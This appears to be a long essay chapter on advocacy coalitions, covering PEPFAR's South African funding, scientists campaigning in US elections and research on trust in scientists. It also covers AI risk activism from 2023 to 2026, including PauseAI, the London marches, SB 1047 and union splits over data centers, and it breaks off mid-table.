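The United States became South Africa's largest foreign partner on AIDS through a different alliance. In January 2003 George W. Bush proposed spending $15 billion over five years on the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). Anthony Fauci, whom ACT UP had once protested against, helped to design it. Evangelical Christians, many of whose churches ran missions and hospitals in Africa, gave Republicans a reason to support it. Senator Jesse Helms had opposed AIDS programs for years but changed his mind after evangelical leaders lobbied him. The Congressional Black Caucus and AIDS activists had already been asking for such money. The House passed the bill by 375 votes to 41.

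The partners disagreed about sex, so to keep conservatives' support, the law reserved a third of prevention money for promoting abstinence until marriage and required funded groups to oppose prostitution. Many AIDS activists thought these rules harmful, but the arrangement lasted twenty years, under Congresses and presidents of both parties. Climate campaigners never found a comparable bargain. PEPFAR's cost was small and spread across all taxpayers, and no American industry stood to lose from it.

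Abortion eventually divided the coalition. In 2023 Representative Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican who had sponsored the previous renewal, joined anti-abortion groups in accusing the Biden administration of using PEPFAR to promote abortion. PEPFAR's five-year authorization lapsed, and in 2024 Congress extended it for only a year. The program could continue without a renewal as long as Congress kept funding it. In July 2025 Senate Republicans removed a $400 million PEPFAR cut from a package of spending reductions that Donald Trump wanted.

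They could not make the president spend the money in South Africa. In February 2025 Trump halted aid to the country, citing its land laws, disputed claims of genocide against white Afrikaners and its case against Israel at the International Court of Justice. In June 2026 the State Department announced that it was winding down PEPFAR there, according to ABC News' *South African civil groups warn of dire impact* (2026). Most programs were to end by September and support for essential staff by March 2027. None of Trump's objections concerned AIDS, so the program's results and its evangelical supporters were of little help in answering them.

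PEPFAR had provided more than $400 million a year, equal to about 17 percent of the government's HIV budget. The South African state bought 90 percent of the country's AIDS drugs and the Global Fund, an international health fund, paid for the rest, so the treatment that TAC had won was better protected than the services that American money supported. Section27, the successor to the AIDS Law Project, studied three districts and found that clinics under pressure had protected treatment at the expense of prevention. The Anova Health Institute had laid off about 3,000 health workers. Liezl Human (2026), in *World's largest research funder lifts ban on South Africa*, reported one reversal in August, when the US National Institutes of Health resumed funding research there after almost eighteen months.

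Patients were the first to notice the missing staff. At the international AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro in July, Belinda Tewela, a South African health worker with HIV, described longer waits and "real" shortages in clinics, according to allAfrica (2026). By December, more than 1,600 people had lost access to dedicated transgender clinics for HIV treatment and prevention, allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reported.

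## Scientists as campaigners and candidates in American elections

Some American scientists have tried to influence who gets elected, at first by giving money to candidates and later by running themselves. By 2018, dozens of scientists were running for Congress. Other movements in the United States, including AIDS activists, climate campaigners and supporters of the nuclear freeze, mostly lobbied officeholders. South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign likewise put pressure on the governing party but ran no candidates against it.

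### Szilard's fund for Senate candidates

In late 1961 the physicist Leo Szilard toured universities with a speech called "Are We on the Road to War?" He asked his listeners to pledge 2 percent of their income to candidates who would work for arms control. The Council for a Livable World grew out of those pledges in 1962. According to the council, Szilard ran it from a desk in the lobby of the Washington hotel where he lived. He had hoped for $25 million, and when far less came in, he joked that threatening to withhold a donation worked as well on congressmen as promising one.

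The Council's scientists and political specialists picked a few candidates whose views on nuclear weapons they trusted. Members wrote checks to these candidates but mailed them to the Council, which forwarded them together so that each candidate knew which cause the donors supported. The Council concentrated on the Senate, which votes on treaties and gives every state two seats. In 1962 its members sent more than $20,000 to George McGovern, a Democrat running in South Dakota. That was about eight cents for every vote cast in the race, compared with a third of a cent per vote for the same sum in New York.

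McGovern won by 597 votes and became the state's first Democratic senator in 26 years. The Council's money could easily have decided so close a race, but so could many other things. He became an early critic of the Vietnam War. His vote for the 1963 test ban treaty mattered less, since the Senate approved it by 80 to 19.

The Council backed candidates from both parties. A letter it sent supporters before the 1974 elections, now in the University of California San Diego's library, listed sixteen senators they might want to support, four of them Republicans. The organization was still publishing regular updates in August 2026. By its own count, it has helped elect nearly 400 members of Congress, and it raised nearly $1.2 million for candidates in 2018. Many of those members would have won without its help. The Council has lasted longer than most expert groups, partly because it asks its members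 only to write a check and trust its list.

### Scientists against Goldwater

Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, had proposed cutting American ground forces in Europe by at least a third. The Federation of American Scientists explained to its members in *Nuclear Weapons in Campaign* (1964) that, to compensate, he wanted NATO commanders to have the power to use tactical nuclear weapons in an emergency. This gave scientists a reason to oppose him on a subject they knew well.

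Scientists and Engineers for Johnson and Humphrey recruited tens of thousands of members. Its leaders included Jerome Wiesner, John F. Kennedy's former science adviser, and George Kistiakowsky, Dwight Eisenhower's. Kistiakowsky's presence made it harder to dismiss the group as a collection of Democrats. In *Committee of scientists and engineers for Johnson and Humphrey* (Chemical and Engineering News, 1964), a supporter of the Pennsylvania branch insisted that the branch had members from both parties and was carrying out a social responsibility.

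The group lent its reputation to Lyndon Johnson, but there is little evidence that it persuaded many voters. Young (1964), who covered one of its rallies at Harvard, called it possibly the lowest-keyed of the campaign and noted that most of the audience seemed to have come to have their views confirmed. Johnson did not need the group's help to win, since he took 61 percent of the national vote.

The scientists also got little in return. Johnson received them at the White House in October and said he relied on his science adviser more each day (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks at a Meeting of "Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey"*). They already had that kind of access, and it gave them little influence over the Vietnam War. In 1968 Kistiakowsky stopped advising the Pentagon in protest. He later chaired the Council for a Livable World, which had kept its distance from presidents.

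Some scientists who feared Goldwater had been uneasy about campaigning. The journalist Daniel Greenberg, quoted in The New Atlantis, thought scientists went back to staying out of presidential elections because of these misgivings and because no later candidate frightened them as much. They campaigned again in 2004, when ten Nobel laureates joined a tour of battleground states to argue that George W. Bush, who went on to win, had politicized science. The Nation's *Scientists and Engineers for Change* reported that the organizers had no ties to John Kerry's campaign and that their members included a registered Republican.

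### The 2017 March for Science

In January 2017, just after the Women's March against Donald Trump, a discussion on Reddit prompted Jonathan Berman, a postdoctoral researcher in Texas, and several others to plan a march for science. They wanted it to be political but not partisan, defending research funding and the use of evidence in government without opposing Trump by name.

Many scientists doubted that the public would notice the distinction. Robert Young, a coastal geologist, argued in the *New York Times* that a march would only convince Trump's supporters that scientists were another interest group. He urged his colleagues to visit churches, schools and county fairs instead. Supporters of the march replied that the administration was already proposing deep cuts to research, and that staying silent was also a political choice. The American Association for the Advancement of Science,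 the country's largest general scientific society, decided to take part in the march.

Organizers also argued over who the march was for. They published a statement on diversity and rewrote it several times after scientists complained about what it left out. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that identity politics was compromising the march's goals, while the paleoecologist Jacquelyn Gill left the organizing committee because she thought its leaders were resisting the subject. Both disputes came from uncertainty about the march's purpose. Discrimination inside science was a main issue if the march was about who benefits from science, but a distraction if it was only about research budgets. The organizers had announced a date before settling this, and had about three months to do so in public.

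On April 22, Earth Day, people marched in more than 600 places. Organizers estimated the crowd in Washington at 100,000 and the worldwide total at over a million, though such estimates tend to be generous. Two weeks later Congress gave the National Institutes of Health $2 billion more, although Trump had wanted to cut its budget. The marchers can take little credit for the increase, because the Republicans in charge of the health budget had also raised the agency's funding substantially the year before Trump took office and had made clear that they meant to continue.

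The 2018 march took place in fewer than half as many cities as the first, with much smaller crowds, and some former organizers publicly accused the national leadership of being secretive about money and decisions. By the end of the decade the organization had faded and could no longer mobilize the experienced volunteers from the first march. When Trump's second administration froze and canceled research grants in 2025, Colette Delawalla, a graduate student at Emory University, helped start Stand Up for Science, which held rallies in Washington and other cities that March.

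### 314 Action's candidates

Shaughnessy Naughton, a chemist who had twice lost Democratic primaries for a House seat in Pennsylvania, founded 314 Action in 2016 and named it after the first digits of pi. The group recruits Democrats with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine, trains them to run, and spends money to elect them. It says more than 7,000 scientists have asked about running and that it has helped elect over 500. 314 Action's *A Science Movement* also claims that the group has six million members, but most are probably people on a mailing list. The group's candidates still have to build local organizations themselves.

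The first wave of candidates struggled, as beginners often do. Nearly 50 Democrats with scientific or technical backgrounds ran for the House in 2018, and 30 of them lost in the primaries, The Scientist reported. 314 Action endorsed 22 federal candidates and spent more than $2 million on the midterms, according to E&E News, and seven of the 22 won. All seven took seats that Republicans had held, including Kim Schrier, a pediatrician, in Washington State and Sean Casten, a biochemical engineer, in Illinois. But Democrats had a very good year, gaining about 40 seats in all, so most of the new members were not scientists.

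Their victories helped give Democrats the House majority, which put Eddie Bernice Johnson, a former nurse, in charge of the House science committee. Its previous chairman had spent years attacking climate scientists. Eight years later, four of the seven were still in the House as Democrats. Joe Cunningham of South Carolina lost in 2020 and Elaine Luria of Virginia in 2022. Jeff Van Drew, a New Jersey dentist, became a Republican a year after 314 Action helped elect him.

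Most of the newcomers did worse than expected in 2020, even though the pandemic might have been expected to help such candidates. A physician lost a Senate race in Kansas and an orthopedic surgeon lost one in Alaska. Scientific American's *New Scientist-Candidates for U.S. Congress Fared Worse Than Expected in 2020* (2020) reported that 12 of the 14 House incumbents with the group's endorsement won, with one race still undecided at the time. Incumbents usually win, so that record is weak evidence of scientists' appeal to voters.

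The group's 2024 results show how much the headline number can hide. 314 Action (2025) counts 248 Democratic scientists elected that year:

| Office | Winners |
|---|---|
| House seats taken from Republicans | 3 |
| New members in other House seats | 4 |
| Representatives re-elected | 13 |
| Senators re-elected | 3 |
| State and local offices | 225 |

The three seats taken from Republicans, in New York, Oregon and California, are the strongest part of that record, because Democrats failed to win back the House. But Joe Biden had carried all three districts in 2020. In Iowa, Christina Bohannan, an engineer and law professor, lost to a Republican by 799 votes.

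Applications to 314 Action nearly tripled in 2026, Eos reported, after the Trump administration had cut research funding and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had dismissed the government's vaccine advisers. The group spent more than $22 million by mid-October, about ten times what it had spent in 2018. *Six STEM Candidates on Frontlines of Taking Back The House*, which Giagnorio (2026) wrote for the group, reports that $14.5 million of this went to Democratic primaries. Spending on primaries was a sensible way to get more scientists into Congress, because few people vote in them and the winner in a safe district is almost sure of a seat. It could do little to change which party controlled Congress, because whoever won such a primary would be a Democrat.

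The other $7.6 million went to six competitive House districts, and almost half of it supported Richard Pan, a pediatrician in California. At least four of the six candidates won. *The STEM Swing* (Knurick, 2026) lists the emergency physician Amish Shah in Arizona and Manny Rutinel in Colorado among those who took Republican seats. Rebecca Bennett, a former Navy test pilot with a degree in chemical engineering, won in New Jersey. *Meet the Doctors and Scientists Who Won in the Midterms* (Haupt, 2026) pictured Pan with the winners.

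Four of six is a good result, but any party would expect to win about three of six toss-up races in an ordinary year, and 2026 was a strong year for Democrats. They took 43 House seats from Republicans, with some races still undecided when Knurick was writing, and won control of both chambers. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by super PACs funded by AI companies also lost. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate.) To show that scientific training won votes, researchers would have to compare these candidates with other Democrats in similar districts.

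The Senate results are more suggestive. Annie Andrews, a pediatrician who had campaigned on a measles outbreak in her state, won in South Carolina, where Democrats had not won a Senate race since 1998. The physician and epidemiologist Abdul El-Sayed won in Michigan. Andrews's victory is the better evidence that medical experience can help candidates in states that favor the other party, but one race in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere is not conclusive.

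Other winners had much easier districts. Daniel Biss, a mathematician, and Jasmine Clark, a microbiologist, won seats in Illinois and Georgia that Democrats already held, so their election adds scientific knowledge to Congress without changing the balance between the parties. Scientists in Congress may still influence other members, who can informally ask a colleague about a vaccine trial. But the new members do not take office until January 2027, and the president can veto their bills.

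314 Action's definition of a scientist is also broad, but it leaves out Republicans. The group's October memo describes Rutinel as a former state representative and first responder, whereas Knurick calls him a microbiologist. *It was a big night for doctors to win seats in Congress* (Simmons-Duffin, 2026) notes that most of the physicians who have served in Congress were Republicans. John Cowan, a Republican neurosurgeon who had studied physics, won a House seat in Georgia in 2026, and *수학·의학·생물학·공학⋯과학자들, 美의회 대거 입성* (김, 2026), a Korean summary of *New York Times* reporting, includes him among the scientists elected that year.

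### What campaigning does to trust in scientists

Young's warning about the March for Science could be tested. Matthew Motta, a political scientist, surveyed the same group of Americans, recruited online, shortly before and shortly after the march. After the march, liberals felt modestly warmer toward scientists and conservatives modestly cooler. Neither group's opinion of scientific research changed much. Motta had no comparison group of people who had missed the news of the march, so other events that week could have contributed to the changes. He also could not tell from the survey whether they lasted.

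In a more controlled test of advocacy, published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from only reporting a finding to urging a particular policy. Readers rated him about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear plants. None of the statements significantly affected trust in climate scientists as a group.

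The nuclear result does not fit a simple rule. Both policies would cut emissions, so readers were not objecting to advocacy itself. They may have disliked nuclear power or wondered why a climate scientist was promoting it.

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer Floyd Zhang, then a doctoral student at Stanford, showed some of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and showed the others an item about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who didn't. When Zhang offered participants articles about COVID-19 vaccines, the endorsement cut Trump supporters' requests for *Nature*'s articles by more than a third. It also lowered their trust in scientists generally, though by less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement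 changed anyone's view of either candidate.

So the journal lost readers among the people who most needed persuading about vaccines, and gained almost nothing. *Nature*'s editors replied in 2023 that they would still endorse candidates when necessary, because staying silent about Trump's record would have been worse. Their argument is defensible as a view of their duty, but not as a claim that the endorsement was useful. Zhang's experiment probably overstates the damage in one respect, because everyone in the treatment group learned of the endorsement, while most Trump voters in 2020 never heard of it.

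In a study first circulated in 2024, Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg asked Americans to rate the credibility of fictional academics whose profiles showed different political posts. Participants rated the neutral academics as most credible, and ratings fell as the posts became more partisan. The drop was largest among people who disagreed with the academic's politics.

These results are compatible because the experiments tested reactions to different things. A climate scientist who wants limits on emissions is recommending a policy close to their research, and a conservative reader can disagree with it without seeing the scientist as a political opponent. Endorsing a candidate means taking a position on other issues too, such as taxes and abortion, and shows the other candidate's supporters that the endorser wants them to lose.

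Averages can hide the kind of damage Motta found. Suppose Democrats' trust in scientists averages 80 on a 100-point scale and Republicans' averages 60, and there are equal numbers of each. If a march raises Democrats' trust to 84 and lowers Republicans' to 56, the overall average is still 70, and a poll that did not separate the parties would show no change.

In Pew surveys, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85 percent in April 2020 to 66 percent in late 2024. Disputes over lockdowns, masks and vaccines are a much likelier cause of a drop that large than the march or *Nature*, neither of which can explain most of it. But a group that has already lost trust among one party's voters has more reason to be careful about how it enters elections.

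Zhang studied an endorsement by a journal, and the harm it did may not extend to a pediatrician who runs for the Senate. Voters expect candidates to have a party, and a candidate speaks only for herself. 314 Action comes closer to what *Nature* did when it calls a Democratic House a "pro-science majority" in its memo. The Council for a Livable World avoided that problem in the 1970s by recommending senators of both parties. This worked while some Republican senators wanted arms control. 314 Action would have trouble finding Republicans today who would run against Kennedy's health policies, but its rule would exclude even those who did.

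## AI risk advocates and their possible allies, 2023 to 2026

AI risk advocates campaign for limits or safeguards on advanced AI because they fear it could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Before 2023 most of them were researchers, philosophers and donors who relied on an insider strategy of taking jobs at AI companies and advising officials. They also argued with each other online. By the end of 2026 some were marching through London, and others thought trying to build a mass movement was a serious mistake.

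### From open letters to hunger strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning since the 2000s about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His readers were mostly a small online group. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the subject a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

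In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Unlike Linus Pauling's petition against nuclear tests, which called for an agreement between governments, the statement proposed no specific policy. That helps to explain why people who were racing to build the technology could support it.

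PauseAI, founded that spring by the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, gave people something to do after signing. Its protests were tiny at first. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, explained that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

The insider strategy was producing more results at that point. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain set up an institute that hired researchers from leading laboratories to test models, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Then Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to delay and weaken its act. Technology investors also began spending heavily on elections. Some advocates concluded that officials would not resist the industry unless voters wanted them to.

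In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. The same month, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He had found a brief PauseAI protest too easy to ignore and told Transformer that activists put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

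A year later, some of the starkest warnings came from current and former employees of the AI companies. On September 8, 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within ten days, campaigners had taken Hubinger's figure to the prime minister's door, according to International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

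In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. But such polls are very weak evidence of how much an issue matters to voters. The nuclear freeze was about as popular in 1984, when Reagan, who opposed it, won re-election.

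Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, are probably a more salient issue than superintelligence because people encounter them locally and can speak about them at planning meetings. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which opposition to a local data center rose from 49 percent in March to 61 percent in July.

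### Actors, populists and two bills

California's SB 1047 was the advocates' first major attempt to write their concerns into American law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose neglect led to a disaster, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

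OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but the legislature passed it in August. In September more than 120 actors, directors and writers, including Mark Ruffalo and Jane Fonda, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, supported it too. The union had gone on strike in 2023 partly over studios' use of AI to copy performers, and *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes a second strike, by video game voice actors.

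Performers and AI risk advocates had the same opponents but needed different laws. On September 17, 2024, Newsom signed two bills that restricted digital copies of performers' voices and likenesses, and on September 29 he vetoed SB 1047. He said it covered models because of their size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He had already given performers the laws they most needed, so he probably risked little by disappointing them on this one. Still, the vetoed bill led to a milder law, much as California's failed nuclear ballot measure had in 1976. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

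By then a wider coalition had protected the states' power to pass such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Democrats, unions and child-safety groups objected. So did seventeen Republican governors, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

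The margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Days earlier, Blackburn had agreed to a shorter ban with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, and then changed her mind. Cruz also voted to remove the ban once he saw he would lose. In the September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht credits Bannon and Blackburn with turning popular support for regulation into votes, and calls PauseAI's part minor by comparison.

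The opponents of the ban on state AI laws could win together in 2025 because they only had to stop it, without deciding what a national AI law should contain. Members of the coalition in Roxbury, Boston, had likewise agreed to oppose a laboratory but quarreled over a bill to regulate it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the allies had to defend those laws again.

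### The London marches

At the end of February 2026, PauseAI and a new group, Pull the Plug, held what was then Britain's largest protest against AI. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped to found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier, intending it to be a popular movement. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that attendance peaked at about 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

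The marchers passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction. A lecturer who had won a class action against Apple talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying artists' work, and a musician proposed licensing legitimate uses of AI. Many people brought up data centers and water. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's international organization, told them they had all "arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

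The two organizers wanted different things from the government. PauseAI wants a moratorium on the most advanced AI systems, while Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people whose decisions about AI would be legally binding. An assembly might vote for a pause, but it might also decide that benefits such as better hospitals were worth the risk.

In the fall the groups marched separately. PauseAI drew about 1,000 people on November 21, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, a report on a small news site. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026) put the number in the hundreds. On December 5 Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people to Downing Street. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student groups, and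 listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage but not extinction. The clearest local grievance was that of 35 people from north Devon, who had come by coach to oppose a data center near their town, according to Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*.

PauseAI, which focused on extinction, seems to have drawn at least as many people as Pull the Plug, which raised a broader range of concerns, though the counts are too rough for a firm comparison. Both crowds were tiny compared with those at London's largest marches.

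### Unions on both sides

Unions could offer AI risk advocates far more members than any of these groups, but unions disagree with one another about AI because it helps some workers and threatens others. Data centers need electricians, plumbers and ironworkers. A trade association survey cited by Jacobin found that union members do about a third of data center construction, three times their share of construction overall.

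North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of construction unions, has partnered with OpenAI and says the two agreed to cooperate on training, policy and project permits. In April 2026 it announced a labor agreement for a data center campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan, and it expects the project to employ more than 2,500 tradespeople (NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026)). Fortune (2026) describes the building trades as a visible force against local opposition to data centers and against bills hostile to them.

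That September, five of these unions, including the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, joined OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and its data center company QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance will start in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. It offers to help state and local officials write standards for data centers, and in return hopes they will not impose moratoriums. The alliance's polling found that 67 percent of people in Ohio viewed data centers unfavorably and 18 percent favorably, but that opinion reversed when companies promised low electricity bills, jobs and tax revenue. This explains why the alliance wants unions to make the case for data centers.

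Other unions worry mainly about jobs. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes the Teamsters' campaign to require a human safety operator in driverless trucks and taxis. The AFL-CIO wants states to limit AI surveillance of workers. At its June convention, it tried to satisfy everyone with a resolution that acknowledged the threat to jobs but accepted "responsible data center growth" if union members built the centers.

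The organizer Stephen Lerner, who helped lead the Justice for Janitors campaign, wants unions to join the opponents of data centers. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he notes that the unionized share of construction workers has fallen from 80 percent at the end of the Second World War to 11 percent now. He thinks a building boom will distract unions from organizing the rest of the industry and leave them weaker when it ends. He may be right about the long run, but he offers an electrician in Michigan solidarity instead of a job that starts this year, and construction unions rejected the Green New Deal for the same reason.

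AI risk advocates could try to avoid this quarrel by demanding limits on dangerous models but not on data center construction. That would work if they asked for safety tests or incident reports, which don't take work away from electricians. It would be much harder with a real pause, because companies are building data centers to train and run more powerful models.

### Leicht's case against a movement

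Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made the fullest argument that AI risk advocates should not build a popular movement. His first reason is that nobody yet knows which policies will reduce the danger, so the right demand keeps changing. A law that capped training at a set number of arithmetic operations, a common measure of a model's size, could be obsolete within two years. People join movements for specific demands, and they tend to see a change of demand as betrayal. A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, and opponents of nuclear fallout could measure the strontium in baby teeth, but there is no such measure of the risk of extinction.

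He also expects other causes to take over. The argument about losing control of AI is complicated, so organizers will recruit people through anger about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and those people will stay for the causes that brought them. Politicians could then satisfy the public's wish for "AI regulation" with laws that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

His third reason concerns astroturfing, or presenting a funded campaign as spontaneous. Leicht thinks senators opposed the ban on state laws because they believed the anger about it was real. A movement of 5,000 people matters to a senator as a sign of what many others think, but not if a few wealthy donors created it. Trump's officials were already watching who paid for AI safety groups. Finally, Leicht fears that protesters' excesses would damage the experts' credibility, since most people know too little about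 the field to tell one group from another. He prefers narrow organizations with their own constituencies, such as the youth group Encode, which has combined AI policy with laws against child sexual abuse material.

The astroturfing argument is the strongest of the four, because AI safety groups do depend on a small number of funders. The charge has sometimes failed, though. Reagan's claim that foreign agents were involved in the nuclear freeze campaign did it little harm because its support was so broad. AI risk advocates would have to recruit members and small donors in many places to be as hard to discredit.

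Events have weakened Leicht's argument that activists could hurt the credibility of sober experts by making them sound extreme. A year after Leicht made it, Irreplaceable, a new American campaign, could fill its website with alarming quotations from AI companies' own employees and executives.

PauseAI's organizers acknowledge the risk of capture but think they can manage it. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that it welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions. De Simone, who used to work on environmental policy, wants messages for both parties because climate change became a partisan issue. Jeffrey Heninger drew the same lesson from the history of climate change. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, thinks many specialists underestimate how well the public can understand complex subjects. Joseph Miller, who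 leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. But that campaign took twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery, and Miller's members fear they have far less time.

### One slogan and several laws

De Simone's condition, that allies must support the same solution, is hard to meet in a large coalition. The possible partners' demands differ much more than their slogans do.

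| Group | Main concern | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Catastrophe, including extinction | A moratorium on the most advanced AI |
| Pull the Plug | Control of AI by large companies | Binding citizens' assemblies |
| Screen actors | Copies of their voices and faces | Consent and pay for digital replicas |
| Teamsters | Loss of driving jobs | A human operator in driverless vehicles |
| Building trades | Construction work | Union labor on data centers, and no moratoriums |
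| North Devon residents | Water, land and consultation | No data center near their town |

The Irreplaceable campaign tried to cover most of these concerns with the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national unions launched the campaign in August 2026, and its partners included National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement. It organized walkouts in 50 American cities on October 20. About two dozen people attended the walkout outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers" (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026)).

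Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* compares its organizers to the million people who marched for the nuclear freeze in 1982. The nuclear freeze is an awkward model because Congress rewrote Randall Forsberg's fairly specific demand until members could vote for both the freeze and new missiles. "Freeze AI" is much vaguer. Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored one bill to halt the construction of data centers and another to ban superintelligence. Supporters of the slogan could count passing either bill as a victory, but if only the data center bill passed, laboratories could keep training new models in the data centers they already have.

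Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works at an AI company, expects that people who misunderstand AI would outnumber those who understand it in a broad alliance, and cites the dispute over data centers' water use as an example. Rogers thinks the groups might agree on a common aim if they met regularly. So far they mostly meet at marches, which are better for showing how many people support a cause than for agreeing on a demand.

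Some of the partners may also narrow the movement's appeal. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. It describes itself as cross-partisan and hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election. But it was also a partner in the October walkout, along with the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE. A Republican who agrees with Humans in Control about superintelligence might not want to protest alongside those groups.

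### Whether radicals help moderates

Leicht's warning about disruptive protesters concerns the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's more extreme groups do to its moderate ones. Psychologists have tested both possibilities. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff showed people accounts of protests and found that extreme actions, such as blocking a highway or damaging property, reduced support for the movement responsible.

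But Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found in 2022 that radical tactics can help a moderate group that does not use them. In two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate, participants read about a moderate group and a second group that was either moderate or radical. The moderate group won more support when the second group used radical tactics, because it looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

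A real protest produced a similar result on a much smaller scale. In November 2022 activists from Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London for several days. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, an increase of about 37 people in the sample. The rise was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil, but everyone in Britain could see the news, so the researchers had no comparison group.

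In Germany, by contrast, surveys by the research group More in Common found that support for the climate movement fell from 68 percent in 2021 to 34 percent in 2023, after activists had spent months gluing themselves to roads. Germans were also arguing about a law to replace gas boilers in 2023, so the road blockades cannot explain the whole fall. The two findings are compatible because a disruptive group can make a well-known moderate organization look better while the movement as a whole becomes less popular.

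Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates whom the public sees as separate. The evidence supports that condition, but AI risk advocates do not yet meet it. British people had known Friends of the Earth for fifty years and could tell it apart from Just Stop Oil, but few people know any AI safety group. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that reports attributed to a member of Stop AI, a more confrontational group than PauseAI. Both groups condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. But after someone attacked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, still presented them together as groups facing questions.

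### Harrison's estimates of past protests

The optimists' main evidence is historical. In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison replied to the claim that nobody has ever held back a powerful technology. He defined protest broadly, to include open letters and lobbying by campaign groups, and estimated how much it had raised the probability of several decisions.

| Decision | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
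|---|---|
| Britain's tighter climate policies, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
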